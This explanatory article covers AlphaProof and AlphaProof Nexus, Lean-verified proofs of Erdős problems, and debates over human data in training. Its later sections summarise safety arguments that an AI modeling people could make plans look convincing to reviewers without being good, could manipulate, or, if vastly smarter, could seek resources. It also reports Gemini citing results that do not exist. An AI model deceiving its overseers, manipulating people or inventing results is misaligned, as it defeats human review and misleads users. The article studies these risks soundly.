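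In a run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, Gemini's answer was no, and it broke the proof into smaller claims. AlphaProof proved the bounds on the size of the sets but failed on the claim that contained the main difficulty. Gemini then divided that claim into easier ones, including one that nearly equal powers exist, and AlphaProof proved them all.

### Correct proofs of the wrong question

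The Lean statement for Problem 125 originally used natural density instead, which is the value that the share approaches. Some sets don't have a natural density. For example, numbers with an even number of decimal digits make up 91% of the numbers up to 99, 9% up to 999, and 91% up to 9,999, and the share keeps swinging back and forth. Nexus first answered the question for natural density, then solved the lower-density version after the team changed the statement.

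The answer to another Erdős problem depended on the definition of density. Problem 741 begins with a set A in which the sums of two members make up a positive share of the whole numbers. It asks whether we can always split A into two parts so that the sums within each part also make up a positive share. Nexus proved that the answer is no under natural density. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalog of Erdős problems, suggested that Erdős probably meant upper density, the highest level that the share keeps coming close to. Nexus also proved that the answer is yes under that definition.

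Lean can't detect this kind of error, because both versions are legitimate mathematics. A better translator might not have avoided it either, since the original wording was ambiguous and somebody had to judge what Erdős probably meant.

A problem's author can sometimes clarify what was intended. Nexus solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green explained that the challenge was about complex numbers. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample, the researchers stated it in Lean, and Nexus proved that it worked. *h1* (2026) reports proving eight results from the Formal Conjectures collection with a later Lean prover, including two graph theory conjectures whose formal statements also needed correction before the proof.

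### Old ideas in new proofs

Nexus solved open problems, but many of its methods were familiar. One of its proofs about divisibility uses a construction by Behrend, which produces large sets without three evenly spaced numbers. After DeepMind shared the solutions, readers noticed that a small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would also have answered the questions. Another proof resembles an earlier counterexample by Ruzsa.

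This doesn't mean that Nexus copied its proofs. Mathematicians also combine known techniques, and Nexus had to find combinations that worked and complete every step. But a general model may have been trained on the relevant papers, so the discoveries are weak evidence of learning without human data. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from reproducing a published solution to combining known results in an original way, and say it can be hard to tell where a particular solution belongs. Lean can't settle this because it accepts both old and new proofs.

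Published counts can hide the same difficulty. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project that screened 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open and reported 13 successes. Some were solutions the system had found in the literature, so 13 out of 700 isn't the rate at which it produced new proofs.

Training on so much mathematics also leads general models to make up plausible results. In some of Nexus's failed attempts, Gemini left gaps for results that it presented as established, but the researchers found that these results didn't exist. Nexus couldn't count these attempts as proofs because each gap still contained a `sorry`.

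### How much AlphaProof added

Tsoukalas and colleagues tested simpler versions of Nexus on the nine Erdős problems that the full version had solved. The basic version, which had only Gemini and feedback from Lean, solved all nine. The extra parts helped on some problems but not others, as the results for three of them show. Each percentage is the share of ten trials that succeeded, with ten Gemini agents in each trial.

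| Version | Problem 125 | Problem 152 | Problem 12, part 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| With AlphaProof | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| With the shared pool | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| With both | 50% | 10% | 80% |

On Problem 125, the shared pool helped only in combination with AlphaProof. On Problem 152, the basic version was much more reliable than the full one. With only ten trials, small differences, such as one success compared with two, mean little. The choice of problems also favored the full version, because the other versions were not tested on the 344 problems it had failed to solve.

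The general model mattered more than AlphaProof. When the researchers replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the smaller Gemini 3.0 Flash, the system solved none of the nine problems, even with AlphaProof. AlphaProof alone didn't solve any either.

This last result doesn't mean that AlphaProof's training failed. A Gemini-based system had already solved all nine problems, so the test couldn't reveal any that suited AlphaProof better. AlphaProof also ran as an ordinary search, with about 64 TPU-hours per problem and without the test-time learning behind its best contest results. The two systems also differed in network, training data and way of working, so the comparison shows that Gemini was better at planning these research proofs, but not whether its training on human text was the reason.

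Newer general models have done better without AlphaProof. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave three of them the same 492 conjectures, with a limit of $50 each. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, compared with 9% for Nexus. The newer models' figures include disproofs, whereas DeepMind counted only proofs, so the real gap may be smaller. Most models still fail on harder problems. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty, and asked five AI systems to resolve them in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four solved none.

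### Lean as a final check

Lean gave Nexus feedback throughout its work. In some of the best-known results of 2026, a general model found a proof in ordinary language, and Lean was used only afterward.

One of these results concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic. The task is to decide whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that all its conditions hold, where each condition involves up to three variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time this takes in the worst cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables. An internal OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model found the proof on October 16, and OpenAI verified it in Lean the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*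 adds that the limit on running time proved in Lean is slightly weaker than the paper's, but still refutes the hypothesis.

The order of events shows that the search for this proof didn't depend on Lean's feedback the way AlphaProof's search did. The model could still have trained with Lean.

Translating a finished proof into Lean can be a large task. Aletheia, an agent based on Gemini Deep Think, solved an Erdős problem in ordinary language, and the system described in *LeanMarathon* (2026) translated the solution into 8,513 lines of Lean. Many results have no Lean version yet. OpenAI announced solutions to 372 mathematical problems in October 2026, but only 127 came with code for checking them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

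A published proof may differ from its Lean version. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof didn't match the one in the paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the equations break down may therefore be reading an argument that Lean never checked.

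## Arguments over whether AlphaProof learned from people

General models such as Gemini clearly learned from people, but AlphaProof's prover is harder to classify. Some researchers cite it as a success for trial and error, while others point out that people supplied its practice problems. AI safety researchers raise a separate concern about how much such a system learns about people in the process.

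### A thousand machine proofs for each human one

The best-known case for trial and error is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by Silver and Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, one of whom advised the AlphaProof project. The paper argues that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman, because good human data is running out and can't contain theorems that nobody has found yet. An agent therefore has to produce its own data by acting and observing the results, and the data has to get better as the agent does.

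AlphaProof is one of the main examples in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton. They write that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more. The abstract by Hubert and colleagues similarly credits "learning at scale from grounded experience". Experience is grounded when the feedback comes from the environment, in this case Lean, and not from a person's opinion of the attempt.

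The figure of 100,000 human proofs looks about right, since the 300,000 Mathlib steps would then average three per proof. The figure of 100 million proofs is harder to confirm. It is close to the 80 million practice statements Nature Asia reports and matches the number forum users mentioned in 2024, so Silver and Sutton may have mistaken a count of statements for a count of proofs.

They could also be right, since the prover may have proved many statements more than once. A hundred million proofs of ten steps each would give a billion training examples, which is compatible with the main training, where examples from the prover's own proofs were used about 3.7 billion times. If there were only 40 million proofs, the ratio would be 400 to one instead of 1,000 to one, and the argument would be no weaker.

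A bigger problem is that the ratio depends on what one counts. The last two rows of this table are estimates based on DeepMind's published training settings, and they exclude test-time learning.

| What is counted | From people | From the prover | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs, according to Silver and Sutton | 100,000 | 100 million | 0.1% |
| Examples used in the main reinforcement learning | 410 million | 3.7 billion | 10% |
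| Examples used in all training, including pre-training | 12.7 billion | 3.7 billion | 78% |

All three rows describe the same prover. The human share rises in the second row because the learner reused each Mathlib step so often, and in the third because people wrote most of the mathematics and code used in pre-training. The third row is a rough comparison, since a long passage of text and a single tactic each count as one example.

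### Why a small seed can matter

None of these counts can show whether the prover needed the human part. An earlier prover from OpenAI helps to explain why. In a 2022 discussion, *openai solves some formal math olympiad problems*, participants looked at one of its proofs, which was a single command:

```lean
nlinarith [sq_nonneg (b - a), sq_nonneg (c - b), sq_nonneg (c - a)]
```

The hints in brackets state that three squares aren't negative. One participant estimated that a solution like this takes about ten symbols, with 10 to 100 choices for each, and that perhaps a dozen of the combinations work. Random typing would then succeed about once in 830 million tries with ten choices per symbol, or about once in eight billion billion with 100.

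A program that learns only from its own successful proofs can't start learning until it finds one. Suppose a few human proofs raise its chance of success to one in a thousand. The program then begins to succeed and learn from its successes, and its own proofs soon far outnumber the human ones. A ratio of 1,000 machine proofs to each human proof may just mean that the human proofs were effective in getting the learning started.

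A small amount of initial human data can also turn out to be unnecessary. AlphaGo began with human games, and its successors learned without them. DeepMind's supplement reports no run of AlphaProof without initial human data, but Silver's new company may eventually provide some evidence. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company aims to scale up reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data. This is an investor's description of a goal, but the goal goes well beyond what AlphaProof attempted.

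Silver and Sutton acknowledge that AlphaProof used human data. They mention the human proofs in the same sentence as the machine-made ones, and a footnote warns that experience and human data aren't exact opposites. They write that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that people are part of that experience. AlphaProof's prover was in a similar position. It found most of its training proofs by trial and error, using problems, definitions and tactics that people had supplied. The argument from experience is therefore strong for the main stage of training if "without human data" means without human solutions to copy, but it has little bearing on who chose the problems or made the tools.

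AlphaProof also only partly met Silver and Sutton's own standard. They expect an improving agent to outgrow any fixed method of generating data. The prover could produce better proofs as it improved, but its set of 80 million statements stayed the same except when test-time learning added new ones.

They also worry that a system that imitates people will inherit human mistakes. They suggest that an agent trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might have explained a physical problem in Newton's terms, and would have needed contact with the real world to get any further. Lean gives a prover this kind of contact when checking validity, because it rejects an invalid step whoever suggested it. It does not correct the choice of subject, so every proof could still pass even if the practice problems contained too many inequalities and too few problems about games.

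### "Go forth and prove theorems"

On the day DeepMind announced AlphaProof, Andy Jiang, a participant in the forum discussion that Wieser had opened, imagined a system closer to the spirit of AlphaZero. It would be given the raw Lean code and told to "go forth and prove theorems", and would become good at proving whatever that code could easily express. AlphaProof instead learned from the distribution of competition problems, meaning the kinds of problem that contests set and how often each appears. Jiang thought AlphaProof's approach was probably easier but would generalize less well, and he wasn't sure the other approach was possible at all.

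Jiang's contrast is about who chooses the problems, and AlphaProof clearly depended on people for that. But the imaginary system would depend on people too. It could choose its own problems, but it would state them using definitions people wrote for Mathlib. The Lean code also comes with Mathlib's tactics and, unless somebody removes them, hundreds of thousands of human proofs.

The distribution matters because contest problems share features that a prover can exploit. They have short statements and, almost always, a known solution. Inequalities tend to be symmetrical, with the two sides equal when the variables are equal, so squares of differences are useful for proving them. OpenAI's prover finished two Olympiad-style problems with the same three squares. AlphaProof's hints for the 2020 inequality included a − b, b − c and c − d.

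An inequality with coefficients picked almost at random looks different:

3a² − 7ab + 5b² ≥ 0.

This is true for all real a and b, because the left side equals 3(a − 7b/6)² + 11b²/12. The usual square, (a − b)², doesn't help prove it. A prover trained on inequalities like this would have to learn a general method for finding the right square, while one trained on contest problems could solve many of them by trying a few common squares. The prover trained on contest problems would do better in a contest but might do worse on other problems.

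There isn't much evidence on whether AlphaProof became too specialized. Its weakness in combinatorics is a poor test, since contests include many combinatorics problems. Its failure on the nine Erdős problems that a Gemini-based system had already solved is also a poor test. In the same forum discussion, Joseph Myers suggested a more informative experiment: give a prover unsolved problems with elementary statements, and see which of the known facts about them it finds. A prover that had mainly learned contest techniques would presumably rediscover the facts that those techniques can prove and miss many of the others.

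Specialization may have been worth its drawbacks, because untargeted problems helped so little in Bailey and colleagues' experiment. DeepMind wanted to do well at the Olympiad, and human problems steered the prover toward that goal.

Silver and Sutton prefer to base rewards on what actually happens rather than on a person's judgment in advance. Rewards from Lean's proof checks fit this preference, but people had already used their judgment to choose which questions were worth answering. Similarly, a student who works through past exam papers without looking at the solutions really does learn to solve the problems, but somebody else chose what the student should study.

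### Why some researchers want systems that know little about people

The AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant raised a separate issue in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They urged caution about advanced AI systems that contain "human models", meaning learned models of how people think or what they value or approve of.

Kumar and Garrabrant are mainly concerned with checking a system's work. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and people review the plan before building it. If the system has learned what people find convincing, the plan may look good to them without being good. If the system knows only about transit, a plan that looks good is more likely to be good. They compare this to an exam, where a high score means less if the student has studied past tests instead of the subject.

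They also expect bugs to be more dangerous in a system that understands people, because knowing how to satisfy people is close to knowing how to manipulate them. Two other worries are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and because people pursue goals, a system that models them might end up containing parts that pursue goals of their own.

These concerns are about what the training data reveals about people. The usual argument about "human data" is about where the data came from, which is a separate question. A program that learned to sell insurance by trial and error would copy nobody, but it would learn a great deal about its customers. Silver and Sutton's examples include a health assistant that would learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. A program trained on old tables of logarithms would depend entirely on human work but learn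 almost nothing about the people who did it.

Theorem proving is one of Kumar and Garrabrant's examples of a task that doesn't depend on people, and AlphaProof closely fits their argument about checking. Lean's kernel checks the proof, and understanding human psychology wouldn't help a prover get a bad proof past it. A prover might conceivably exploit a bug in the kernel, but it would need to understand Lean to do so. People still have to check that the formal statement is the right one, which is much less work than checking a long proof.

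The participants in the 2022 discussion disagreed about how reassuring this was. One called research like OpenAI's prover very harmful and said it should stop. Another found it strange to single out this work, which seemed some of the best available for safety, and cited Kumar and Garrabrant's essay. Someone replied that proofs and computer programs are closely related, so a system that can prove theorems may not be far from one that can write AI programs. The same person argued that the hard part of making AI safe is working out which definitions and theorems are needed, and a prover doesn't help with that. Having little information about people makes a prover less dangerous in some ways, but a powerful one could still speed up the development of systems that have more.

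### What the prover could have learned about people

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) offers a way to think about what the prover learned. In this later conversation with Garrabrant, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, mainly argued that the task largely determines how much a system learns about people. The two also came to agree that the type of feedback matters. Feedback on results can be nearly independent of people, while feedback on the process that led to them tends to carry information about how people think. Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, though he admitted to making up the number. It would hardly make a difference for a sales or marketing system, because the task is already about people.

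AlphaProof's prover had two kinds of training signal. One came from Lean, which checked only whether a finished proof was correct. The other came from Mathlib steps, which made up a tenth of the examples in the main training and showed what a person did at a particular point in a proof. The prover therefore had many chances to learn how people write formal mathematics.

AlphaProof probably also learned a little about everyday life. DeepMind hasn't listed the texts used in pre-training, but school mathematics is full of wages, ages and train journeys, and computer code contains sign-up forms, error messages and programmers' comments to each other. The 300 billion tokens would include a lot of this material. AlphaProof would still have learned far less about people from it than a general language model learns from novels, news and conversations.

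Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even very abstract puzzles contain information about their designers, and this is also true of purely formal problems. A 1987 Olympiad problem involves the equation f(f(n)) = n + 1987, and the 2024 snail problem has a board with 2,024 rows. A prover could learn that numbers around 2,000 turn up surprisingly often, though the formal statements wouldn't include the reason, which is that contest organizers like to use the year.

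Mathlib's style also reflects the preferences of its contributors. Its names follow English words, and its tactics automate the steps that they found tedious. The rule that 1/0 = 0 suggests that they would rather accept an odd definition than keep proving that denominators aren't zero.

These are facts about people as mathematicians, and they seem hard to use for deception or manipulation. The training also gave the prover little reason to learn more about people, since its rewards came from Lean and it could act only by writing tactics. A sense of what problem-setters like might help it guess which method will work, but knowing what makes people angry or trusting wouldn't, because mathematical facts don't depend on anyone's feelings. This is the best argument that a prover can learn from a large amount of human mathematics and remain almost ignorant of human minds.

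Ignorance of human thinking has a drawback, which Garrabrant accepted. A system that develops its own way of reasoning may end up with an alien one that people find hard to oversee. Kim Morrison, who read AlphaProof's strange code as a sign of self-play, was also a little worried that future AI systems and human mathematicians might not be able to understand each other. With Lean proofs, this is mostly an inconvenience, because the kernel can check a proof that no person can follow. The transit planner has no kernel to check its work, so people would need to understand its reasons.

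The advantage may also disappear as systems become more capable. Shah agreed that a system restricted to science and mathematics would be lower-risk if it were somewhat smarter than people, but was much more afraid of a vastly smarter one, which, if it had goals, might want more resources and quickly learn about the people who controlled them. AlphaProof's prover is far from such a system, since it can only send tactics to Lean.

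### The formalizer knew much more

The formalizer was a different kind of model. Suppose it receives this exercise: "At a party, everyone shakes hands with everyone else once. There are 45 handshakes. How many people are there?" It might write:

```lean
theorem handshakes (n : ℕ) (h : n.choose 2 = 45) : n = 10 := by sorry
```

Here `n.choose 2` is the number of ways to pick two people out of n. To write this, the formalizer has to use facts that the exercise leaves out because every reader knows them: a handshake takes two people, nobody shakes their own hand, and Ann shaking hands with Bob is the same event as Bob shaking hands with Ann. The prover doesn't need these facts, because it receives only a question about numbers.

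Kumar and Garrabrant foresaw that this step would be difficult. They wrote that avoiding human models requires a way to turn useful tasks into precise ones that don't depend on people, and that either people or systems without human models would have to do the conversion. They found it hard to see how to automate this without modeling people. DeepMind automated it with a version of Gemini, which had learned from a vast amount of human writing. Gemini also suggested answers during the 2024 contest, and a language model wrote the variants for test-time learning. AlphaProof as a whole therefore doesn't show that a system can reach Olympiad level without a model that contains a great deal of information about people.

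It also gives some support to Shah's doubt that anyone could train a system to reason well about science in general without learning from people, because learning from them is so much easier. Garrabrant was more hopeful, and mentioned a system that learned mathematics through something like self-play. Minimo, which started from only axioms, is a small example. AlphaProof's prover resembles Minimo during the main training, but only because Gemini had already translated the human problems into Lean.

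For safety, though, what a model of people can influence may matter more than whether the system contains one. The formalizer could affect the prover only through Lean statements, which leave out nearly everything about the human setting. People can read any statement that matters, as they did for the contest problems. The formalizer, which contains information about people, writes the questions, while the prover, which contains little, searches for the proofs. This arrangement might keep much of the benefit that Kumar and Garrabrant were looking for.

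AlphaProof Nexus no longer has this separation, because Gemini, the model that encodes the most information about people, also does most of the reasoning. Lean's check on the finished proof is as independent of human psychology as before. Gemini's comments on its progress are less independent, as is any explanation it might give a mathematician of why the proof works.
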